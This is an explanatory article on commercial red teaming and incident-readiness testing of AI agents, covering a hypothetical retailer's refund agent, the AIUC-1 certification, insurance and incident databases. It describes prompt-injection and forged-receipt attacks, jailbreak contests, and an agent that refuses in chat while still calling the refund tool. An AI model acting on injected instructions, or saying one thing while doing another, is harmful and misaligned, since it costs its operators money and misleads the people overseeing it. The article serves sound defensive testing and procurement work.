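# Commercial red teaming for AI incidents: how outside providers test whether an organisation is ready

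## What is being tested, and by whom

Red teaming means testing a system or an organisation by acting as an adversary, or by provoking failures, under agreed rules. In commercial red teaming for AI incidents, a company that builds or uses an AI system (the client) pays an outside firm (the provider) to attack the system or stage an incident around it, and to report how the system and the staff responded.

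Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that talks to customers and can send refunds through the payments system. Company policy allows refunds within thirty days with proof of purchase. A provider's testers pose as customers. Some claim that parcels never arrived, some paste forged order confirmations into the chat, and one hides an instruction to the agent in the text of a returns form, an attack called prompt injection. The agent pays forty claims that it should have refused. The retailer is hypothetical, but Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*, a guide from a vendor of testing software, cites a real case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's advice.

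The provider can learn two separate things from that morning. The first is whether the agent issues the refunds, how often, and after what kind of approach. Finding this out takes a system test, which the provider could run on a copy of the agent without anyone in the retailer's finance team knowing. The second is who at the retailer notices that money is leaving, who has both the authority and the password to stop the agent, and who is told. This takes a readiness test, which can't be run on an isolated copy of the agent because no staff are watching it.

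A good result on a test of the agent is weak evidence of how well the organisation would respond to an attack, and vice versa. An agent may fall for only one attack in a hundred, but if nobody reads the refund ledger until the end of the month, an attacker can repeat the one that works for weeks. Another agent may be easily fooled but have a payments team that freezes it within minutes.

"Who is told" has several answers. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, separates four kinds of communication: coordination among the people handling an incident, formal notice to customers or regulators, statements to the public, and voluntary sharing with other organisations. It also distinguishes escalation, which means more resources or time, from elevation, which brings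 in more senior management. A support supervisor who asks a second engineer for help has escalated the refund problem, but the finance director may still know nothing about it.

### Incidents and clocks

The guidance by Nelson and colleagues follows US federal law in defining an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or is about to violate law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. This definition fits the refund agent badly. The forged receipts probably qualify, as fraud. But if there were no attacker, and the agent had simply misread the thirty-day rule and overpaid honest customers, it would have had authority to pay, no data would have leaked and no system would have gone down. A security team using the federal definition could reasonably conclude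 that it had no incident, and so not use its response plan. The client and provider need a wider definition for AI systems. The working definition here is an occurrence in which an AI system, under attack or through its own failure, causes harm or is about to.

Detection is the organisation's valid recognition that such an incident is under way. An alert counts as detection only once someone has looked at it and judged it correctly. Nelson and colleagues use "containment" to mean preventing the incident from expanding. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, describes the technical work of containing an AI system: identifying the failure mode while the incident is running, isolating the system or rolling it back to a safe state, and putting a patch or workaround in place before the damage compounds. The paper calls this capability "nascent".

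Time to detect runs from the first harmful event until the organisation first correctly recognises it. Time to contain runs from detection until the harm can no longer continue or spread. Suppose the first wrongful refund goes out at 9:00. At 9:40 a monitoring tool raises an alert, but an analyst attributes the spike to a sales promotion and closes the alert. At 11:15 a supervisor reads some of the chats and sees that the agent is paying refunds on forged receipts. An engineer cuts the agent off from the payments system at 11:50, but refunds already in the queue keep going out until someone cancels them at 12:20. Time to detect is 135 minutes and time to contain is 65. A provider that counted the 9:40 alert as detection would report a time to detect of 40 minutes, making the client look much faster than it was.

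Published response times need the same care. *AIR* (2026), a study of automated incident response inside AI agents, reports a "check time" that starts when a rule fires and ends when the software decides that an incident has occurred. The paper warns against comparing its figures with the usual security metrics, which cover whole breaches and often run from days to months. Check time also differs in a way that matters for the retailer, because the clock never starts for a harm that no rule covers.

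### Several services under one name

A client shopping for help with the refund agent will meet at least six services. The table applies each of them to the retailer.

| Service | What the provider does | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Pursues a goal, such as extracting £10,000 in refunds, by any route the rules allow | An account of the routes that worked and, if the rules extend to staff, of what the defenders saw |
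| Penetration test | Searches the agent and its surrounding software for weaknesses and exploits them | A list of exploitable weaknesses, with fixes |
| Model evaluation | Puts a set of refund requests to the model and scores the answers | Scores that allow comparison between models or versions |
| Audit | Compares the retailer's controls and records with a written standard | A finding of conformity, or a list of gaps |
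| Tabletop exercise | Talks staff through the refund scenario and asks what they would do | Notes on unclear roles and missing procedures |
| Live test | Stages the refunds on working systems, usually without warning the staff who should notice | A timed record of what monitoring and staff did |

Sources separate these types of test less neatly than the table does. CIS, the Center for Internet Security, distinguishes scanning, which only checks for known weaknesses, from penetration testing, which exploits a weakness to see how far an attacker could get. It says red teams also exploit weaknesses, but imitate a specific adversary or type of adversary. The NIST control text in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises* instead distinguishes a red team exercise by its also examining whether the organisation can mount an effective defence. *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security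 Assessment* (2026), from 7ASecurity, a firm that sells penetration tests, applies this second distinction to AI, with penetration testing looking for every possible vulnerability and red teaming simulating a targeted attack to test detection and response. By that definition, red teaming the refund agent would have to include the finance team.

An audit can be very different from these tests. Under CIS's published measures for its penetration-testing control, for example, the assessor checks whether documentation of a testing programme exists, counts how many of five required components it contains, and fails the client if the last update is more than twelve months old. A retailer could pass these checks even if its AI agent gave every customer a refund.

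The two kinds of exercise differ in whether people act or only discuss what they would do. In a tabletop, as JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise* describes it, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, and nobody deploys equipment. The nearest official term for a live test is "operations-based" exercise, which FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, uses in *Exercise Descriptions* for exercises that involve actual reaction, such as starting communications or mobilising people. That category includes drills that everyone knows about, so it is broader than the unannounced live test in the table.

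Vendors use "AI red teaming" for several of these. NTT DATA's *AI Red Teaming* offers a model evaluation to customers who cannot decide which model to buy. *AI Red Teaming* from Bridewell, a British security consultancy, promises sustained multi-step attacks and includes a stage for "monitoring system and organisational response". The benefits Bridewell advertises are understanding the AI system's resilience, discovering vulnerabilities and validating controls and guardrails. The attacks and monitoring sound like a readiness test, but a buyer could not tell from this description whether anyone will time the staff's response.

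Marketing is only one reason the meaning of "red teaming" is unclear, because practitioners also use the term differently. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described it as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk-management expert described it as advance testing to keep harmful content out of the outputs. Another interviewee's team of four divided up a list of keywords to monitor. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls the term's current meaning overly broad. A client is therefore better off ignoring the name and asking what the provider will observe.

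### How the meaning shifted

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the Soviet side. Computer security practitioners adopted the term and kept the idea of opposing sides. The official US definition, reproduced in NIST's *red team* glossary entry, describes a team that emulates an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security posture, partly to show what works for the defenders in an operational environment.

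With language models, the target of red teaming became the model, with no staff defending it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that would draw harmful answers out of another, and Anthropic paid crowd workers to attempt the same by hand. In 2023 the DEF CON hacker conference hosted a public challenge of this type. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reflects this change in its working definition of red teaming as structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a review in which Friedler and colleagues drew on the DEF CON event to argue that red teaming cannot effectively assess the harms that arise once people use AI in social settings.

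Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, show how far AI and cybersecurity red teaming had diverged. Using an earlier systematic review, they plotted the stages of an engagement that appear in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. The team exploited an AI component in every AI paper and in none of the cybersecurity papers. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a team would settle its scope and rules. Published papers are an imperfect guide to commercial work, since a provider may scope an engagement carefully without publishing anything about it, but the gap is hard to explain by reporting habits alone.

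Sinha and colleagues want the two practices merged because attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is in the AI or in other software. They also set out the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that cybersecurity's structure would be wrong for testing it at a time of rapid change. For agents that use tools, the argument for merging seems right. The refund agent can write a flawless refusal in the chat and call the refund function anyway, and a tester who reads only the chat will record that the agent passed. *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a February 2026 Help Net Security article on buyers' criteria from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, reports that providers that test model output without testing tool calls miss the risks that matter most in agents. The article lists the rate of unsafe tool calls among the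 measures a buyer should ask for. That rate is a better measure for the system test, but it does not cover the organisation's staff.

### The stages of an engagement

The number of stages in a red teaming exercise varies by source, but the sequence is much the same. Bridewell lists five stages, and OWASP's draft testing manual has eight phases, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to it. The fullest public account, the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* from Japan's AI Safety Institute, has fifteen steps.

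The client and provider first set the scope by agreeing which system to test, whether to test it in the development, staging or operating environment, and how much the testers will know about its internal workings. Japan AISI advises a contract that covers confidential information, security measures, a ban on subcontracting and, where needed, audits of the provider. It also suggests a clause on liability for anything that goes wrong during the test. The scope also determines what the provider can find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank, where lockpicks help a red team that is testing the building but look suspicious on one that is trying to talk its way past employees.

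The next steps are threat research and scenario design. The provider works out who would want wrongful refunds and how they would try to get them, and writes the scenario, which is the scripted course of the incident. Japan AISI has testers start from risks to the business and derive the attacks from those, with help from people who know the trade. At the retailer, that might be a fraud analyst. For a readiness test, the script also needs injects, which are events the provider feeds to participants during the exercise, such as an angry email from a customer whose card received somebody else's refund.

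Rules of engagement keep the test from causing a real incident. Here they might cap the total payout, route the money to accounts the provider controls, name the two or three people at the retailer who know about the test, and give each of them a way to stop it. Those people need to be chosen carefully, because if the head of payments is one of them, the provider can't observe how the head of payments would respond without warning.

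During execution, testers run each attack more than once because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Japan AISI recommends deciding beforehand what counts as success and how many attempts to make. Observing the system test as it runs mostly means logging inputs, outputs and tool calls. A readiness test also needs someone to write down when each person noticed a problem, what they believed was happening and whom they called, because staff are poor at reconstructing this later, once they know it was a test.

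The report sets out the findings and their consequences for the business, and the client fixes what it can before a retest. CIS asks organisations to validate their security measures after every penetration test and, if necessary, to change them so that they detect the techniques the testers used. Japan AISI cautions that even if every attack in an exercise fails, real attackers may still succeed, because the testers had limited time and resources.

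Japan AISI defines red teaming as a check on the "response structure" as well as on countermeasures, but its stated purpose is to find vulnerabilities in the AI system and harden it. Confirming the escalation flow is step five, a preparation for the attacks. Similarly, the eight phases in NeuralTrust's summary end by turning successful attacks into useful monitoring rules for the defenders, but no phase checks whether a defender responds when a rule fires. A client could follow either method and still not know whether its own people would have noticed the refunds.

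### Who does the testing

Clients hire outside providers partly for independence and partly because they lack the staff. Japan AISI wants whoever plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system, and suggests a third party if the organisation is short of experts. Even very large firms report gaps. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) announced unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of outside specialists, on the grounds that no single internal team can cover every language, region and technical field.

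Security consultancies such as Bridewell have added AI services to their existing business in penetration testing and security monitoring. Specialist AI testing firms such as Irregular concentrate on advanced models and the systems around them. Crowd and prize platforms such as HackerOne invite many independent researchers to test a target and pay them for what they find. *Reality Check* (2025) argues for opening tests to the general public too, because people with no training in attacks can find failures, for instance across cultures or languages, that experts would not think to look for. Software vendors such as Promptfoo sell tools that let clients run attacks themselves, as often as they like. METR, the best-known non-profit evaluator, studies what frontier models can do and how developers oversee them. Certifiers attest that somebody has met a standard, but that may be the tester rather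 than the client. CREST, for example, accredits security-testing companies, including Bridewell, but its accreditation does not cover the refund agent being tested.

These providers differ in more than their prices and incentives. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* warns buyers about superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings, which only try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Software and crowds can do much better than that on a system test, and the number of attempts they can make helps when an attack works one time in a hundred. A readiness test requires a different kind of access, because the provider has to know who is on shift, see the internal alerts and be able to interview the analyst who closed the 9:40 alert. A consultancy that already works with the client's security staff is better placed to get that access, but it may end up grading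 monitoring that it helped to set up.

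## How the service is sold, priced and certified

How a client pays for red teaming affects what the provider looks for. The simplest arrangement is a fixed-scope engagement, in which the retailer would pay a consultancy for an agreed number of days to attack the refund agent and write a report. The consultancy earns the same fee whether it finds ten ways to extract a refund or none, but a bad result makes the client more likely to buy further work. One seller on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's catalogue of software and services for businesses, offers an AI test that ends with "a findings workshop and a retainer proposal".

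Few providers publish prices, and many of the public figures come from British government purchasing. *G Cloud 14* (2026), one supplier's rate card in the catalogue from which UK public bodies buy cloud services, lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, ordinary penetration testing at £1,200 and a red team engagement at £1,800. Razorthorn, a British security consultancy, offers "AI Red Teaming" in the same catalogue for £950 to £1,250 a day. Faculty, an AI company, charges £700 to £3,000 a day for a safety service that includes red-teaming exercises. Two testers working on the refund agent for a five-day week would cost the retailer £16,000 at the first supplier's AI penetration testing rate and as little as £9,500 at Razorthorn's. Razorthorn lists incident response testing as a separate service, so a retailer that ordered only the AI red teaming would probably get only a system test.

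Contract awards give totals instead of rates. According to Contracts Finder (2024), a UK government register, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Gray Swan, an American AI security company, a four-month contract worth £440,000. Gray Swan was to build tests of how well models can hack and how easily attackers can get past the safeguards on AI agents. At £1,600 a day, £440,000 would buy 275 days of one tester's time. Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* records a smaller award by the same department, £160,750 to Turing Innovations Limited. Both contracts were for government research on AI models, so they are a poor guide to what a retailer would pay, and neither describes a readiness test.

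Under a retainer, the client pays for continuing access to the provider's staff. PublicTechnology describes a similar UK government contract with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. After a planning stage, Pattern Labs would supply advice, reports, code and data for five months and meet a researcher from the government's AI Safety Institute every week. The institute also arranged ordinary penetration tests of up to 20 applications a year, as needed, under a £150,000 contract listed on Find a Tender. Retainers suit AI systems because these systems change so often. An agent tested in March may be running on a different model by May. The provider hopes the client will renew, which encourages it to learn the client's systems well, but also to stay on good terms with the managers whose decisions it criticises.

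Subscriptions provide automated attacks instead of a consultant's time. F5, a networking and security company, lists its AI Red Team software at $100,000 for twelve months. The price rises with the number of reports the client buys, each covering one automated campaign. DeepKeep sells packages containing a set number of attack runs. Protectt.ai's *AIProtectt* includes two scans of AI agents a month, after which the client pays for each type of attack it runs. Protect AI lists "GenAI Red Teaming" at $1 a year, presumably as a placeholder for a negotiated price.

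These vendors earn more when clients run more tests. This suits clients who need many runs, whether to find an attack that works one time in a hundred or to recheck an agent after every update. But vendors earn as much from a run that repeats last month's harmless prompts as from one that finds a new way into the payments system.

In a prize contest, by contrast, testers are paid only if they succeed. Gray Swan relaunched its public contest platform, the Arena, on October 20, 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants hide instructions in web pages or forum posts that an agent will read while doing a task, much as the retailer's attacker did in a returns form.

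A contest gives attackers a strong incentive to break the system. It is less informative when nobody wins, because the sponsor can't easily tell whether the agent was robust or contestants found the scenario too tedious for the money. It also doesn't test the organisation at all, since Gray Swan runs the agents in simulated environments with no client staff monitoring them. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where participants sign nondisclosure agreements and the models sometimes lack their usual safeguards.

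### AIUC-1: a test, a certificate and an insurance policy

The most elaborate form of commercial red teaming links testing to a certificate and the certificate to insurance. Its main promoter is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Rune Kvist, as saying that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He thinks an AI system that passes AIUC's tests could get better insurance terms, as a car with airbags does.

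AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents. The company attached the full text of the July 2026 release to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The release contains 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 specific controls under these requirements, half mandatory and half optional.

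Certification starts with a gap assessment. AIUC's staff gather the client's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, look for what is missing and help the client fill the gaps, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to carry out the audits. Next, AIUC attacks the production system, trying among other things to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. An accredited auditor then examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. The certificate lasts twelve months, but it stays valid only if the client has the agent tested at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

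The text of the standard shows which of these checks involve the agent's behaviour and which involve only the organisation's documents and tools.

| Part of AIUC-1 | What the client needs | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (B001) | Testing at least quarterly, for example with prompt injection and simulated malicious tool use | The agent's behaviour |
| Harmful, out-of-scope and other high-risk outputs (C010–C012) | Tests by outside experts at least every three months | The agent's behaviour |
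| Hallucinations and tool calls (D002, D004) | Tests by outside experts at least every three months | The agent's behaviour |
| Detection of adversarial input (B002) | Monitoring, alerts, response procedures and quarterly reviews | Whether detection tools and procedures exist |
| Activity logs (E015) | Records that would support an investigation | Whether the client keeps usable logs |
| AI failure plans (E001–E003) | Written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations | Whether a plan exists on paper |

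The three failure plans come closest to addressing readiness. Each must name accountable owners and specify how the client will remedy the failure. The plan for security breaches should also appoint someone to lead the response and specify whom to notify and how staff will preserve evidence. The plans for harmful outputs and hallucinations should assign immediate steps, such as freezing the system, to particular staff. These requirements oblige the client to document the plans but not to rehearse them. HITRUST, another certification body, has a comparable requirement that does tell organisations to consider AI-specific threats in their tabletop exercises.

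AIUC's own example involves an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The client shows that it has restricted the agent to approved tools, limited its transactions and kept records of its tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. A tester then tries to make the agent act outside its authority. This would test the retailer's system well, and a cap on refunds would limit the damage even if nobody was watching. But the retailer could pass without anyone finding out whether the analyst who closed the 9:40 alert would do so again. The failure plans don't fit the retailer's problem very well either. If its agent simply misread the thirty-day rule, there would be no security breach. The plans for harmful outputs and hallucinations concern harm to customers, but the money lost would be the retailer's own.

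This omission is odd in a standard written by an insurance company. An agent that overpays for an hour costs an insurer far less than one that overpays for a month, so the insurer has a direct interest in how quickly staff react. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC itself suggested that financial institutions track how long they take to detect, contain and reverse an agent's mistakes, and test whether staff can stop an agent. AIUC-1 requires neither, and its closest provision is an optional suggestion to track how quickly reviewers deal with outputs that the system has flagged.

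Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. The logs might show how staff handled past alerts, but not how they would handle a kind of incident the client has never had.

### The ElevenLabs certificate

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for customer support and sales, was the first company insured under a policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The company says the scenarios were "modeled on documented real-world AI failures", including hallucinations and prompt injection, and credits the tests with "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment".

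The large number of tests shows how much testing was done, but the announcement doesn't give the results. ElevenLabs doesn't report a failure rate, say how serious the failures were or list the incidents behind the scenarios. Readers therefore can't check how closely any test followed a real failure, which is harder to achieve than the phrase suggests. Limebear, who writes for ElevenLabs, notes that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, so the figures should exist. The announcement also omits the insurer's name, the premium and the policy's payout limit.

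ElevenLabs also does not report what its staff noticed. AIUC runs its attacks against production systems, so the several thousand attacks would have been a good opportunity to measure how many raised an alert and how many of those alerts somebody read. AIUC could add that measurement to its quarterly tests at little extra cost if the client agreed not to warn the people on shift.

The certificate has since become part of what ElevenLabs sells. Customers who build agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. According to Limebear, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its enquiry agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time spent configuring the tests. Such a short process is efficient if the platform's safeguards meet most of the requirements, but it would be a bad sign in a readiness test, where the main task is to find out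 how the customer's own staff behave.

### Why clients buy

Customer demand seems to be the main reason to get certified. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the clearest reason to get the certificate would be that buyers ask for it. Schellman, which profits from the audits, reports that large companies increasingly ask suppliers about AI governance before they sign. Insurance matters for the same reason. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant cover.

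A supplier that buys for this reason needs a document to show a customer's procurement department. It gains little from a harder test unless the customer reads past the first page of that document, and nothing from a readiness test that no customer has asked about.

Insurers also put pressure on companies by withdrawing cover for AI losses. Ordinary liability policies once covered many of these losses by default because they did not exclude them. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability insurance. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* describes insurers that cap payouts for AI losses, or that make cover conditional on the client disclosing how it uses and governs AI. Under such a condition, an insurer could refuse a claim because of poor governance,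 as well as charge a higher premium.

Specialist policies fill some of the gap, and they need test results. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes one, developed by the start-up Armilla, that would pay when a chatbot's performance falls significantly below expectations, so someone has to measure the expected performance first.

Figures on how often clients suffer AI losses are weaker evidence than they seem. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. Because one professional may serve hundreds of clients, the survey doesn't show what share of clients had a loss. Chang, Anderson and colleagues, in a joint post by Cisco and AIUC, quote an EY survey in which 64% of companies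 with revenue above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures, but that threshold is less than 0.1% of such a company's revenue.

The EU AI Act is a weaker reason to buy than vendors' frequent references to it might suggest. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. It also requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to be tested before they go on the market. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. SAIG, which certifies individuals' knowledge of AI, records a political agreement on the package on 7 May 2026, so compliance timetables older than that may be out of date.

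The Act lets makers assess most high-risk systems themselves, and a refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary. The retailer could therefore run its agent in the EU or the UK without hiring an outside red team. But EU rules already require some banks to test their live systems.

### Who owns the testers

Larger companies have been buying the specialist firms. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI. The acquired firms all sold protection for AI systems as well as tests of them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to test models from OpenAI and its competitors. Other security companies have built their own services. CrowdStrike, for example, put its AI Red Team Services on Amazon's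 marketplace alongside a tool that connects AI agents to its security platform, according to MSSP Alert's *CrowdStrike expands agentic AI security tools in AWS Marketplace*.

A single seller can supply both the test and the remedy. F5 advertises that its reports can turn findings into fixes for guardrails, the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. Protectt.ai sells a "live shield" alongside its attacks. This lets a client fix a weakness on the day the software finds it, but it also gives the seller a reason to favour problems that its own product solves. A guardrail vendor makes no money from a daily cap in the payments system or a supervisor who reads the ledger every morning, though either might be the best remedy for the refund agent.

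### Independence and its limits

The first argument for outside providers is their independence. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Kvist told Goldman. The comparison is less favourable to AIUC than Kvist intends, because the insurers' institute that crash-tests cars in the United States buys most of them from dealers and publishes bad ratings as well as good ones. Under AIUC-1, by contrast, the company being tested applies and pays, and a company that fails has no certificate to display.

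Outside firms also see many clients' systems. Gray Swan works for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its staff can recognise a weakness in one company's model that they have already seen in another's. No internal team sees this range of systems, although confidentiality agreements limit how much a provider can tell one client about what it learned from another.

Scarce skills are the strongest reason to hire an outside provider. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot. The British department that hired Turing Innovations did so without competition, on the grounds that no other supplier could do the work. But a client with only one possible provider can't credibly threaten to replace it for poor work.

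The client pays for the work, which gives it control over what the provider examines. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the client decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. A company could submit its safest agent and display the badge as if it covered the whole business. The scoping questionnaire that CompliancePoint describes limits this choice somewhat, because an agent that faces customers and handles sensitive data has to meet more of the controls than an internal one, but the client still chooses which agent to submit. The client also picks its auditor. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older security attestation.

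Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings drifted upwards. AIUC also helps clients fix their gaps before it tests them, so a failed test would reflect partly on its own advice.

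The founders reply that insurance corrects the incentive, because losses on agents they had certified would fall on AIUC. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, because they did not insure the bonds they rated. But AIUC works with partner insurers, so the strength of the answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself would bear. If the partners carry most of the risk while AIUC collects fees for testing and certification, the partners, rather than AIUC, have a reason to want strict tests. Timing also matters, because the fees arrive this year and a large claim may take several years to appear.

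Separate auditors are the main safeguard on offer. Schellman presents itself as an assessor only, never a consultant, with no "upselling or conflicts of interest clouding conclusions". Yet Schellman (2026), the press release that announced its role, lists "certification guidance" among the firm's services under the partnership and AI red teaming among its other services. This does not prove that its audits are lenient, but its roles are less separate than its description of itself implies. An auditor's remit can also be narrow. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which leaves the adversarial testing to AIUC.

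Accreditation is supposed to keep auditors honest. For ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, bodies that did not write the standard accredit the certifiers. AIUC accredits its own auditors, so an auditor that was too strict or too lenient would answer to the company whose certificates it helps to sell. Accreditation by an outside body would be a more convincing check, as would a rule barring the firm that tests an agent from also advising on how to repair it.

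AIUC, which declares its commercial interest, told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If one company's tests all miss the same weakness, any of its clients could have that weakness and still be certified.

For now, anyone who relies on the certificate must do much of the checking themselves. Public listings help a little. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* shows an AIUC-1 entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results as well as the yearly certificate. Buyers who care about incidents should also ask when the supplier last used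 its failure plan, whether in an exercise or a real incident, and how long the staff took to stop the agent.

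## What public incident records contain and leave out

ElevenLabs describes its test scenarios as modelled on documented failures. Public incident databases are the obvious places to look for such failures. A failure appears in one only if somebody noticed it and published it, and an editor or a program then added it. Events are missed at every stage, and nobody knows how many. A record can therefore show that a type of failure has happened, and sometimes how, but the number of records can't show how often it happens.

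### Three general databases

Human editors at a small non-profit compile the AI Incident Database (AIID) from news stories, court filings and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They write one record per event, with a description of about 500 characters, and attach later reports of the event to it. Each record names the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.

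If a newspaper reported the retailer's wrongful refunds, the database's editors would date the incident to the first wrongful refund, if they could establish when that was. They would probably put "reportedly" in the title, because the database records allegations without judging whether they are true. If a security researcher had shown that the agent could be tricked but nobody had lost money, the editors would generally put the report in a separate category called "issues".

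The AI Incident Database (AIID) is growing by roughly 50 records a month. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 additions from May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618, and the database's *Large language model developers* page now lists Incident 1783. Few of these records would help a provider that tests agents. Atherton puts only 11 of the 148 under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation. In one of the 11, which is close to the retailer's problem, a Meta support bot reportedly enabled attackers to take over Instagram accounts.

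The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles its incident records automatically from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant, first from a summary and then article by article, and the group gets the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title and summary and fill in fields such as type of harm, severity and country. The OECD does not verify the articles.

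On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times AIID's highest number. A hazard is any event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the monitor applies this definition broadly. Its entries for 4 and 5 December include a speech by the head of MI6, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars and a fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up. A provider could not stage any of these as an incident. The monitor also lists what looks like the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, so its count of distinct events is approximate.

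All the incidents in MIT's AI Incident Tracker come from AIID. A language model uses AIID's reports to label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the first version worked. One call to the model summarised the incident and assigned the risk categories. A second call rated the severity of ten kinds of harm from a structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had caused the model to make errors. In spot checks, the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

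A provider could search the tracker for unintentional failures that caused financial loss, the type of incident the retailer would have if its agent misread the thirty-day rule. But even a perfectly accurate classifier can't add facts that the underlying reports leave out.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) covers only events involving AI systems that act or have access to tools and data, such as coding agents, browser agents and self-driving vehicles. It is unrelated to the study of automated incident response with the same abbreviation. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 source channels, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early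 September 2026.

The compilers admitted a record only if they could retrieve at least one supporting source and quote a passage from it that establishes the event or the vulnerability. They set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. The rule guards against invented or untraceable incidents, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with the labels in view, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently choose the same labels.

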